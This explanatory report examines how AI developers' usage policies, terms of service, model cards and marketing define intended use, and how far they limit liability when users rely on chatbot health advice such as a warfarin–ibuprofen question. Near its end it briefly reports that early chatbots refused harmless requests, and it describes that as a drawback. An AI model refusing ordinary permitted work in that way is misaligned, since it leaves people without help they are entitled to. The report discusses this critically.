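# Developers' stated intended uses and foreseeable reliance on general-purpose AI models

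## What stated use and foreseeable reliance mean

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their developers publish statements about the models' intended uses: usage policies, which list forbidden or conditional uses; terms of service, the contract that a user accepts; and model cards, which set out a model's uses, limits and test results. People rely on the chatbots for many purposes that these statements exclude or leave in doubt. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reports that over 230 million people a week use it for health and wellness advice, according to the medical editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). If one of those people is harmed, there is no simple answer under American or European law to whether the developer's statement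 protects the developer.

### The blood-thinner case

In a hypothetical case, a woman with back pain tells a general-purpose chatbot that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether she can take ibuprofen. The chatbot answers that ibuprofen is safe for her at the ordinary dose. She takes it for a week and is hospitalized with a stomach bleed, which her doctors attribute to the ibuprofen. When she opened her account, she accepted terms under which the chatbot's output is not medical advice. But the developer's advertising shows a man asking the same chatbot about his health and getting a clear, friendly answer.

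The drug interaction in the example is real. The University of Louisville advises patients on warfarin to avoid ibuprofen and related drugs, which affect clotting and may cause serious bleeding in the stomach or intestines. *Bleeding risk using non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs with anticoagulants after venous thromboembolism* (2025) followed 51,794 Danish patients who started blood thinners after a clot. Epocrates' summary, *NSAIDs double bleeding risk in VTE patients on anticoagulants* (2024), reports 3.5 bleeds for every 100 patients followed for a year without such painkillers and 6.3 with them, and a bleeding rate 1.79 times as high with ibuprofen. If that ratio reflects cause and effect, ibuprofen accounts for about 44 percent of the bleeds among patients who take it (0.79 divided by 1.79). A claimant with only this statistic would therefore struggle to show that the drug more likely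 than not caused her own bleed. The doctors' finding removes that problem from the example, so the dispute is about the developer's statement.

The wrong answer is probably less likely than it was a few years ago. *Evaluation of large language model responses to patient questions* (Khan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots in March 2025 on eleven common questions about blood thinners, including whether it is safe to take other medicines. Two pharmacists rated the answers without knowing their source, and ChatGPT-4.5 got the highest average ratings. Results on a related task are worse. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 230 consumer questions about doses of paracetamol and ibuprofen, and the models approved between 14.0 and 60.5 percent of the doses that the study's dosing rules prohibit. One of the more recent models, GPT-5.6-terra,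 approved 14.9 percent. Most of the others were small or old, and the test leaves out interactions with prescription drugs, so it is weak evidence about warfarin.

Reliance on chatbots for health advice has caused harm. Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* retells the case of a 60-year-old man who read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months, and spent three weeks in hospital. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the mistake, but the problem was now what they left out. Chatbots receive so many health questions that even a rare error will reach somebody, and a careful developer would expect this.

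### Use, misuse and reliance

Intended use is the use a developer says its product is for, in any of its documents or promotion. The EU AI Act has a narrower legal term, intended purpose, and the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* covers uses stated in a provider's sales material as well as its instructions. A reasonably foreseeable use is one that a careful maker would expect, whether or not it approves. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the stated purpose, resulting from human behaviour or interactions with other systems that the maker could expect.

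The woman's question was a foreseeable use, but whether it was also an intended one depends on which of the developer's statements counts. Someone who reads only the terms will call it foreseeable misuse, because she treated the chatbot's answer as medical advice after the developer had told her it was not. But a reader who starts from the advertisement will say she used the chatbot exactly as the developer had shown.

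Reliance means acting on a model's output without checking it enough to catch an error that matters. Someone who acts on a chatbot's answer without ringing a pharmacist to check it is relying on it. Researchers more often write about overreliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines it as accepting output that is wrong, or delegating to a system when one should not. The paper distinguishes this behaviour from trust, which is a state of mind. A person can doubt a chatbot's answer and still act on it because it is late and the pharmacy is shut.

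The definition is awkward because the same behaviour can count as appropriate reliance or not, depending on whether the AI's answer is correct. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a mistaken AI diagnosis without comparing it with the patient's symptoms. If the diagnosis had been right, the doctor would have behaved the same way and the patient would not have been harmed. The doctor at least has the training to check the diagnosis against the symptoms. The woman with back pain has no way to check the answer, so telling her to rely only on correct answers doesn't help her.

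How much people check a model's answers also depends on what the developer shows with them. In an experiment with 308 participants, Kim, Vaughan and Liao (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that adding an explanation to an answer made people rely on it more, whether it was right or wrong. Adding sources made them rely less on wrong answers. Reliance therefore depends partly on the user and partly on the design, which complicates any rule that holds only the user responsible for it.

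In ordinary speech, and in much discussion of AI safety, "misuse" suggests someone who means harm, such as a person who wants help making a poison. Neither the AI Act's definition nor the older research on automation requires bad intent; Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a standard typology from 1997 used "misuse" to mean overreliance. The would-be poisoner knows that the developer forbids what he wants, probably disguises his request, and would harm other people. A written ban gives the developer grounds to close his account, but the model's refusal to help protects people more than the ban does. The woman on warfarin hides nothing, injures only herself and believes she is using the product properly. A written limit can protect her only if she reads it, understands it and believes it over the advertisement. Disputes about the legal effect of stated use mostly concern people like her.

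### Why a general-purpose model has no bounded purpose

A power drill makes holes, so its maker can list the materials it suits, test it on them, and warn against the few dangerous things people do with drills. A drug's effects on the body are harder to predict, but its label specifies particular conditions, doses and patients, and the maker has trial results for those. Doctors also prescribe drugs for conditions that are not on the label, but anyone can read the label to see which uses it covers.

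In European product law, the stated purpose determines what the maker has to test. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, give the example of geotextiles, permeable fabrics that builders use to drain or reinforce ground. A fabric intended for roads has to meet one European standard and a fabric intended for dams another, even if the product is the same. A stated purpose can also work against the seller. They describe a French court that cancelled the sale of a pony after six months because it was two centimetres taller than advertised. The difference would not have mattered to most buyers, but the seller had sold the pony for competitions, and it was too tall to enter them.

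Nobody can draw up a comparable list of tests for a general-purpose model. Developers train it on an enormous range of text, and it gains abilities they did not set out to teach. In 2023, Boine and Rolnick gave the example of chess. OpenAI had not trained GPT-4 to play, but it could play a little, probably because its training data described games.

It is hard to write a list of permitted uses for such a product. A short list (drafting, translation, programming) would leave out much of what customers pay for. A broad permission with exceptions would have to separate permitted from excluded requests within a single conversation. The woman might begin by asking the chatbot to put her warfarin leaflet into plainer words, which few developers would want to forbid. Then she asks what ibuprofen does, and then whether she can take it. Somewhere in those three messages she has moved from health information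 to medical advice, though the text box looks the same. A drill's owner notices when it stalls on steel it cannot cut, but a model's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, so its generality can foster what Ibrahim and colleagues call "an illusion of universal competence".

Developers can set some boundaries on how their models are used. A company can train its model to decline questions about drug combinations or to send the user to a pharmacist, and it can sell a narrower product. Each of these options has drawbacks. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, note that a patient who cannot reach or afford a doctor may get information from a chatbot that she would otherwise go without. But keeping the product open to many uses is in part a commercial decision, and lawyers already disagree about its legal consequences. In CEE Legal Matters'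 *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance distinguishes designing a system for a use from merely not preventing that use. Regulators could reply, according to the same article, that a developer whose policy allows a use has acknowledged it as a function of the system.

### Models, systems and the people around them

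The chatbot in the example is a system built around a model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers and over 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and proposed that a model consists of its architecture and its trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. A chatbot may also have standing instructions from the developer, a search tool and filters for sensitive topics. A general-purpose AI system is a usable product built on a general-purpose model.

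The bad answer about ibuprofen could have come from either the model or the app. The model may have learned something false about the two drugs. Or it may have learned the interaction correctly but left out the warning because the app instructed it to keep answers short and reassuring. Where the fault lies can determine who is held responsible. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court did not blame the underlying model, because it found that components of the application had led the model to produce the material.

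In this report, a developer is whoever makes a model or system and offers it under its own name. The AI Act's term is "provider". The Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity, so the woman is a user but not a deployer.

In her case one company made both the model and the chatbot. If a pharmacy chain had instead licensed the model and built its own assistant on it, the chain would be the provider of the system. The developer would supply only the model, under a usage policy that binds the chain and that the woman has never seen. If a nurse at a clinic had asked the chatbot for her, the clinic would be a deployer, and a trained person would have seen the answer before the woman acted on it.

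Under the learned intermediary doctrine in American drug law, a manufacturer that adequately warns the prescribing doctor has met its duty to warn the patient. Etkin and Joralemon argue that the doctrine may still protect a developer whose software advises clinicians, but that its rationale no longer holds when a chatbot advises patients directly, because there is no clinician to receive the warning.

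### Three ways the law can respond

Fault-based liability, which in American law mainly means negligence, depends on the developer's conduct. The injured woman would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonably careful developer would have done, and that this failure caused her injury. Evidence of what the company knew would matter a great deal, including how many health questions it saw, whether it tested the model on drug interactions, and what it changed after complaints. A court would weigh the line in the terms as one precaution, but may decide that a careful company would have taken others. Her own failure to check can reduce her claim or, in some places, defeat it.

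Under strict liability for defective products, the claimant must prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the company was careless. The defect might lie in the design or in a failure to warn about a foreseeable danger. In the United States, strict liability differs less from negligence than its name suggests, because courts often judge designs and warnings by what was reasonable. Etkin and Joralemon consider it unsettled whether strict product liability, negligence or some other theory will govern chatbots that give medication advice directly to patients.

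Under regulation before sale, lawmakers set requirements that a product must meet before it reaches the market. An authority can fine a maker that ignores them, or order the product's withdrawal, even if no one has been injured. Boine and Rolnick trace the AI Act's idea of intended purpose to this branch of law. Under the Act, the stated purpose helps decide whether a system counts as high-risk and so has to meet strict requirements. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, most of those requirements have not yet taken effect. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives 2 December 2027 as the general starting date, moved back from August 2026. A fine under such a law would not pay the woman's hospital bill, so she would still need a liability claim.

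The words "not medical advice" may therefore count as a precaution in one proceeding, a warning in another and evidence of a product's legal category in a third, and they may succeed in one role but fail in another. When does a developer's statement of intended use limit its responsibility, and when should it? If the law always honoured such statements, a company could advertise answers to health questions and disown them in a document its customers seldom read. Developers would be responsible for every use anyone thought of if the law never honoured them, and the cheapest way to manage that risk would be to refuse health questions, even from people with nobody else to ask.

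## How usage policies, terms and model cards define permitted use

In the blood-thinner example, the words "not medical advice" are in the terms the woman accepted when she opened her account. Developers publish several other documents about what their models are for. These documents are meant for different readers and are not always consistent.

### Model cards and system cards

The model card comes closest to a product label. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then mostly at Google, proposed it in 2019 as a short document to accompany a trained model. Their template includes an intended-use section that lists primary uses, primary users and out-of-scope uses. In one example, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, adding cartoon smiles to pictures is in scope and detecting emotions is out of scope. A few lines were enough to describe this model's limits because it does only one thing.

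Companies that offer models for download still use the format. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, displays a text file from each model's folder as its card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional there and often thin. For *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) collected the cards of 1,000 popular models on the site. Of the 926 in English, only 231 had at least 1,000 words of description, not counting code. Length is a crude measure, but a short card for a model with thousands of possible uses cannot exclude many of them in any detail.

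Developers usually publish a system card for a finished product such as ChatGPT or Claude. System cards can be more than a hundred pages long and mostly report safety tests, such as how often the model helps with dangerous requests. Researchers, journalists and regulators read them, but a patient with a question about a painkiller almost certainly does not.

Neither kind of card obliges its reader to do anything. Chae and colleagues argue that a model card can pass on information but cannot set limits on use or divide responsibility between the original developer and the companies that build on its model. Developers use policies and contracts to do both.

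### From approved uses to forbidden ones

OpenAI used to approve uses of its models one at a time. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to February 2021, when the company ruled out tools that generate tweets and Instagram posts. Its guidelines that year listed uses it would almost always approve and uses it would not allow. Companies that built an application on its models had to submit it and wait for approval. In October 2022, OpenAI stopped making them wait. On 9 November 2022, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it stopped requiring them to register applications and said it would instead look for violations through automated and manual monitoring.

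Under the approval system, OpenAI permitted only the uses it had approved, but since the change it has permitted any use that the policy doesn't rule out. It still reviews a few customers' uses in advance, namely national security and law enforcement uses and services that give third parties direct access to its models. A developer can therefore vet uses individually, though probably not for a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use for whatever they like.

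Anthropic has combined general prohibitions with extra conditions for sensitive uses since at least its *Usage Policy* (2024). According to Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026), the current version of the policy is the fifth, and the first dates from September 2023.

### Rules on medical, legal and financial advice

In October 2025 OpenAI adopted a single set of rules for all its products. These *Usage policies* forbid the "provision of tailored advice" in fields where an adviser needs a licence, including medicine and law, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They don't specify who must be providing the advice, or to whom. A lawyer could apply the rule to a start-up selling an AI doctor, or to a woman with back pain who uses ChatGPT to provide herself with tailored medical advice.

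In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson told clients that people could still ask the model for legal, medical and financial advice after OpenAI revised its policies, and that the revisions were essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reached a similar view and reported that Google and Anthropic also use disclaimers to protect themselves. It quoted Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen, who thinks people bear some responsibility for understanding that a machine is not their doctor or lawyer.

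OpenAI's current wording, in force since 20 November 2026, is clearer. It forbids "building or offering AI tools" that give others tailored advice of the kind that requires a licence, again unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Customers also may not suggest that the AI holds professional credentials. The rule no longer covers someone who asks about her own medicine, because she is not building a tool or advising anyone else. Readers could easily miss this change, because OpenAI's summary, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), mentions clarified "requirements for high-stakes uses" but not the advice rule. OpenAI may think the old rule always meant this.

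What counts as appropriate involvement remains undefined. A pharmacist who checks every answer before a customer sees it would surely qualify, but one who approved the tool's instructions once, before launch, might not.

OpenAI separately forbids automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas that include medicine, law, insurance and finance. This rule would prohibit a clinic from letting the model change prescriptions unsupervised, but it has little bearing on a person who reads an answer and then decides what medicine to take.

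Anthropic mostly attaches conditions to professional advice instead of forbidding it. Its *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, sets requirements for what it calls high-risk recommendations in eleven areas. The medical entry includes recommending, starting, stopping or adjusting a medication. The legal entry covers advising someone on their rights or preparing documents for them to sign. The financial entry covers personal tax advice and personalized recommendations to buy or sell particular investments.

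In all these areas, a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must review it before it reaches "an individual who might rely on it". The reviewer needs the training or experience to judge the output, and a licence where the law requires one. The reviewer also remains responsible for the output's accuracy. The customer must also tell the recipient that AI produced the recommendation.

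Anthropic exempts general information, such as an explanation of how a treatment works, if it is not applied to the individual's circumstances. It also exempts help with understanding advice that a qualified person has already given. In replying to the woman's three messages, a model could therefore put her warfarin leaflet into plainer words and explain what ibuprofen does under these exemptions. Telling her that she can take ibuprofen is not exempt, because it is a medical recommendation.

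Who has to meet the conditions is less clear. An earlier Anthropic policy imposed them on businesses that gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* explained that they applied when a model's output reached consumers, not between businesses. The 2026 text applies them to "anyone who uses our products" to make a high-risk recommendation, and Anthropic's definition of users includes individuals on its own apps. Taken literally, this would require a pharmacist to review the chatbot's answer before the woman read it, which is impossible because the app shows it to her immediately.

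A more sensible interpretation is that the conditions bind people who pass a recommendation on to someone else. The duty to disclose the use of AI supports this, since people who consult a chatbot themselves already know they are using AI. But the policy contains no express rule for people who ask about their own treatment. Anthropic also does not appear to have intended to extend the rules much, since its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules.

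Google and Meta provide less guidance on this point. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (December 2024) has a rule for sensitive fields such as healthcare and finance, but it covers automated decisions that damage people's rights without human supervision, and a patient's question is not an automated decision. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) separately restricts the use of models Google releases for health work. The restrictions also apply to models that others derive from the originals, and customers may not let anyone else violate the restrictions.

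Meta's policy for Llama 4, a family of downloadable models from 2025, forbids the unauthorized or unlicensed practice of professions, including medicine, law and finance. The scope of the ban therefore depends on how each state or country regulates those professions, though none counts asking a question about one's own pills as practising medicine.

None of these four companies' current usage policies clearly forbids adults from asking about their own medication. OpenAI's terms of service come closest to forbidding it.

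### Disclaimers and liability caps

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individual customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Residents of those places have separate terms, and companies that buy ChatGPT Enterprise or build on OpenAI's models have a different contract. Under the *Terms of Use*, users agree not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice and to evaluate its accuracy before using it.

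Another sentence in the terms goes much further. It prohibits using output about a person in ways that "could have a legal or material impact" on that person, for example to make medical decisions. OpenAI's lawyers were probably thinking of an employer or landlord judging somebody else, but the sentence does not exempt users' decisions about themselves. It also makes no exception for human review, although the usage policies allow high-stakes automation with such review. A doctor who uses a personal ChatGPT account to think through a patient's treatment could comply with the usage policies and still breach the terms.

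The terms also limit what OpenAI promises and what it will pay. OpenAI provides the service "as is" and disclaims warranties that American sales law may otherwise add to a sale. One is merchantability, a promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purposes. Another is fitness for a particular purpose, which can arise when a seller knows what a buyer wants the product for and the buyer relies on the seller's judgment. This second warranty is awkward for developers of general-purpose models because they know of many purposes their customers have.

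OpenAI also excludes indirect and consequential losses, and caps its total liability at the greater of $100 or the customer's payments over the previous twelve months. Under this cap, a free user could recover at most $100, and someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240. Neither sum would cover much of a hospital stay for a stomach bleed. The customer must also bring most disputes to individual arbitration unless she opts out within 30 days of opening her account. All these limits apply only as far as the law permits, and a court might not apply the cap to a physical injury.

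Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are a contract that includes the company's usage policy. Business customers have separate commercial terms, but the usage policy also binds them.

### Licences for downloadable models

Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run a copy on their own computers. The developer then has no account to suspend, so its control over use depends mainly on the licence. This control appears weak, because most popular models come with no visible usage policy and many of their licences do not allow one.

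Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They checked whether each had a model card, a usage policy and a licence, and searched the cards for safety-related keywords from a risk framework by NIST, the US standards agency. They found that 99.6 percent of the models had a card and 85.0 percent stated a licence, but only 21.2 percent referred to a usage policy.

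This last figure does not count the usage policy that the Chinese company Alibaba has published for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2 percent of the sample. The researchers left it out because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Counting it would have made the share about 40 percent. Leaving it out is reasonable if the aim is to measure what someone who downloads a model will see.

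More popular models were not better documented. Download counts explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a model card contained. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using many such terms and Qwen few. A keyword count shows only that a card mentions a subject, so a vague warning that a model "may generate harmful content" can score as well as a description of a test. The researchers complain that many safety sections consist of such warnings. Even so, the result suggests that heavy use has not created demand for better documents.

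Usage policies can conflict legally with open-source licences. Of the 500 models, 61.4 percent had permissive licences, most often Apache 2.0 (223 models). Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use, change and redistribute the work, and lists the conditions for redistribution exhaustively. Chae and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot grant those rights and then take some back in a separate policy. Standard open-source licences also may not discriminate between fields of use, so a licence that excluded medical advice would not qualify as open source. Alibaba's position is therefore doubtful, because it offers most Qwen models under Apache 2.0 but restricts their use in a separate policy.

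Developers who want enforceable limits can write them into a custom licence, as Meta does for Llama. Chae and colleagues propose a revised version of Apache 2.0 with a usage policy attached. A better licence would remove the contradiction, but open-source licences depend on copyright, and courts may decide that model weights have no human author and so no copyright. Even a valid licence is hard to enforce against someone running the model on a machine the developer cannot monitor.

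### When the terms bind a user

In American law, a contract made online generally requires notice and assent, meaning that the user had a fair chance to see the terms and did something to show agreement. Ticking a box beside the words "I agree" usually satisfies both requirements. Courts are more sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), which Chae and colleagues cite, a federal appeals court refused to hold a shopper to terms behind a link on the bookseller's web pages. He had not clicked the link, and the court did not think the link alone gave him adequate notice.

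OpenAI and Anthropic both state in their terms that people agree to them by using or accessing the service. Someone who never saw that statement could dispute that they had agreed. The outcome usually depends on the sign-up screen, including how visible the link to the terms was and what the button next to it said. The woman in the example accepted the terms when she opened her account, so she would struggle to deny that she had a contract, even if she read none of it. A relative who borrowed her phone to ask about his own tablets would have a better argument that he had not agreed to the terms.

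A user who accepts OpenAI's terms also agrees to comply with its usage policies and "any other documentation, guidelines, or policies we make available to you". On a broad reading, that might include a list of unsuitable uses in a system card, though a court would probably want better evidence that the user knew about the list. OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that materially harm the user's position, but other changes take effect as soon as it posts them.

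A developer's usage policy may not bind people who use its model through another company's product. If a pharmacy chain builds an assistant on Claude, Anthropic counts the chain's customers as users under its policy, but this does not show that they agreed to it. A customer who has seen only the chain's own terms has a strong case that Anthropic's policy does not bind her, and Anthropic's practical remedy is against the chain.

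The same difficulty affects downloadable models. An open-source licence can work without the user's agreement because it permits things that copyright would otherwise prevent. Chae and colleagues argue that a usage policy, because it restricts what the user may do, needs the user's consent or something legally equivalent, which a policy on a separate web page may never get.

### How developers enforce their policies

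Developers enforce the rules on their own services by monitoring use and restricting accounts. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes a combination of automated systems and human review. Anthropic may warn customers, limit or slow their access, or suspend or terminate it. Until November 2026 it reserved these measures for cases where it learned of a violation, but as Rijo points out, it can now act on suspicion alone. Its products also block some outputs in real time, though under the new policy a block does not in itself mean the user broke a rule. OpenAI can also suspend or close accounts, and users can appeal.

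The companies' examples mostly involve people who mean harm. Google's list includes dangerous or illegal activity, attempts to bypass safety protections, non-consensual intimate images and fraud. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes revoking access for people who may be planning violence. When users are in distress, the company instead tries to calm the situation and direct them to help. Closing an account would not protect the health of someone who asks about ibuprofen.

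The rules on professional advice are also hard for developers to enforce. Anthropic can see that a pharmacy's assistant is answering questions about drugs, but it can't easily tell whether a pharmacist reviewed the answers, because that happens on the pharmacy's own systems. It would have to ask the pharmacy for evidence or wait for a complaint.

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the rules against giving unlicensed advice have any effect, because published figures do not show how many users, if any, lost access for breaking them. Anthropic's transparency reports have given totals for banned accounts and appeals, but a total for bans shows only that the company acts against some users. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States.

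### Who could have asked about ibuprofen

Usage policies, terms and model cards treat the woman's question differently depending on whether she asks it herself, puts it to a pharmacy's assistant or has a nurse at a clinic ask for her, even though the answer is the same each time.

| Document | Woman asking for herself | Pharmacy chain offering an assistant | Nurse asking for a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
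| OpenAI usage policies, October 2025 | Unclear | Allowed if a licensed professional is appropriately involved | Allowed if the advice is within the nurse's licence |
| OpenAI usage policies, November 2026 | Not forbidden | Allowed if a licensed professional is appropriately involved | Not forbidden |
| OpenAI consumer terms, January 2026 | May ask, but may not treat the answer as a substitute for professional advice | Do not apply; the business contract does | Probably forbidden on a personal account |
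| Anthropic usage policy, November 2026 | No express rule | Allowed if a qualified person reviews each recommendation and the customer knows AI was involved | Allowed if the nurse is qualified to review the answer and tells the patient about the AI |

OpenAI permits the woman to ask ChatGPT whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and the model may answer, but the company disclaims the answer. If she acts on it without consulting anyone, she breaks her agreement. OpenAI would have grounds to object only to what she does after closing the app, which it has no way of knowing.

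The pharmacy chain faces the strictest conditions. Under Anthropic's policy, the chain's assistant could, without review, explain how blood thinners work, but a qualified person would have to check the answer before the assistant told a particular customer that she may take ibuprofen. Anthropic's own app can give her the same answer with no pharmacist involved, because a usage policy binds the developer's customers and not the developer.

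A developer arguably has reason to require professional review of medical answers when a pharmacy uses its model but not in its own general-purpose chatbot. A pharmacy's customers may assume that a pharmacist stands behind what it tells them, whereas chatbot users know they are talking to a machine. They can also ask it anything, so a developer that required professional review of every medical answer would have to withdraw many of them. But the review requirement shows that the developer considers unreviewed medication advice risky and expects people to rely on it. Users' knowledge that they are talking to a machine is also a weaker justification when, as in this example, the developer advertises the chatbot for health questions.

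## How marketing and product design invite wider reliance

The advertisement in the blood-thinner example is fictional, but real developers also promote their chatbots for uses that their terms disclaim, through advertising, special products for health, law and finance, test scores and executives' public remarks. The way chatbots answer also encourages reliance. Even someone who has never seen an advertisement gets a fluent, personal answer to almost any question, often with no reminder that the developer disclaims responsibility for it.

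### Advertisements and launch events

A Google advertisement for the February 2025 Super Bowl showed a Wisconsin cheese seller using Gemini to write a product description. The text credited Gouda with 50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption, which is far too high, and Google changed it after people noticed. Small print on the screen described the output as a writing aid that was "not intended to be factual". The error was unlikely to hurt anyone, but the advertisement showed the man using the text to sell his goods, and only viewers who read the small print learned that he should have checked it.

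When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, invited a cancer patient to describe how she had used ChatGPT to understand her biopsy report and think through whether to have radiation, on which her doctors disagreed. OpenAI's announcement called GPT-5 its best model yet for health questions but cautioned that ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional. OpenAI's terms at the time also told users not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice. The patient's story fits that caution, since she had doctors and went back to them. But a viewer could reasonably conclude that if ChatGPT can help with a decision about radiation, it can also handle a question about ibuprofen.

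The Florida Attorney General (2026) sued OpenAI in June and describes several of the company's advertising campaigns in the complaint. One shows ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, including by diagnosing crop problems. In others, people use it to fix cars, price tamales or create self-care plans. The complaint also reproduces social media posts that Florida alleges encourage people to trust ChatGPT to manage their healthcare. According to Florida, none of this advertising discloses that ChatGPT can be wrong.

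OpenAI displays a line under ChatGPT's text box warning that it can make mistakes and asking people to check important information. People see OpenAI's marketing before they decide to use the product, but they see this warning only once they are using it. The warning is the same whether they ask about a recipe or a drug interaction, so regular users have little reason to keep noticing it.

### Products for health, law and finance

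Putting "health" in a product's name suggests a specific use, whereas a general advertisement leaves viewers to work out what the chatbot is good for. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and fitness apps. The company suggested using it to understand test results, prepare for appointments and get advice on diet and exercise, and said that more than 260 doctors had helped to develop it. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that the product was meant to support medical care, not replace it, and was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

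Those last words resemble the definition of a medical device in American law, which covers products intended for diagnosing or treating disease. OpenAI may have written them as much for the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates devices, as for patients. They aren't decisive, because the agency's rules allow it to infer a product's intended use from advertising and from what company representatives say. They are also hard for a patient to apply. If ChatGPT Health finds warfarin in her record and tells her to avoid ibuprofen, she has received useful guidance that is very close to treatment advice.

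Anthropic announced its own healthcare offering the same month. It let some subscribers connect their health records so Claude could summarize their medical history and explain test results. The company said Claude would add disclaimers where appropriate and direct people to professionals for personal guidance.

The legal and financial products are mostly for professionals. In early 2026 Anthropic released a legal add-on for Claude that reviews contracts, with a notice that it does not give legal advice and that licensed attorneys should review its analysis. Anthropic's financial service, launched in July 2025, is for analysts and their employers. Disclaimers make more sense for these users than for patients, because a lawyer can review a contract summary and has a professional duty to do so. A patient who reads "consult a professional" may have opened the app because she couldn't get an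 appointment.

### Test scores as promotion

Developers also publish benchmark results, which are models' scores on standard sets of questions. These scores are usually accurate and help researchers compare models, but they also appear in product announcements, where ordinary readers may take them as evidence that a model is fit for use with real patients or clients.

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health, each with criteria that doctors wrote for judging a reply, such as whether it advises the person to seek emergency care. A reply earns points for meeting these criteria and loses points for harmful content. Another model does the grading, and the score is the percentage of possible points earned. OpenAI's o3 model scored 60 percent and the older GPT-4o scored 32 percent. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it cited the new model's higher HealthBench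 scores alongside its statement that ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional.

An average like this can hide the most important error. Suppose the criteria for the warfarin question gave 10 points for warning about bleeding and a total of 15 for explaining things clearly, asking about the pain and suggesting other treatments. A reply that did everything except warn her would score 15 out of 25, or 60 percent. To address this, HealthBench also reports a model's worst score across several replies to the same question, but announcements tend to lead with the average.

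In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers. In its usage policy that month, OpenAI prohibited tailored legal advice without review by a qualified person and said it had not fine-tuned its models to give legal advice. The researcher Eric Martínez later argued that the comparison group included many people who had failed the exam before, and estimated that GPT-4 ranked below the 69th percentile in a more typical group. Even the lower figure would impress a tenant who can't afford a lawyer, but the exam does not test whether a model will prompt the tenant for missing facts or indicate when it lacks information about local rules.

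### What executives tell the public

Altman has promoted reliance on ChatGPT and cautioned against it within a span of weeks, and sometimes in a single speech. In June 2025, he said on OpenAI's podcast that people trusted ChatGPT a surprising amount given that it makes things up, and that they should not trust it that much. In July, he told a Federal Reserve conference that ChatGPT was usually a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world, but that he would not want to entrust his own medical fate to it without a doctor involved. In August, as the Florida complaint notes, he promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

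These remarks may all be sincere, since a system can outperform most doctors on written cases and still make errors that no doctor would make. But the boasts are more memorable than the reservations and more likely to appear in headlines. The remarks also make it harder to argue that OpenAI did not expect reliance, because Altman had noticed how much people trusted ChatGPT before he compared it to a team of experts.

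He has since defended the trade-off. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Iowa's attorney general quoted him as telling Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Most people accept a similar trade for cars and medicines, but drivers and patients usually have a clearer idea of the risks than someone who has never noticed their chatbot give a wrong answer.

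### How design raises reliance

#### Answering instead of refusing

Early chatbots annoyed people by refusing harmless requests, and developers have trained later ones to help more. OpenAI's first Model Spec, a 2024 document on how its models should behave, asked them to give useful information on medical, legal and financial matters without giving regulated advice. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, goes further by encouraging frank advice that fits the person's situation and treating excessive caution as a real drawback. Anthropic's usage policy, however, classifies an individual medication recommendation as high-risk.

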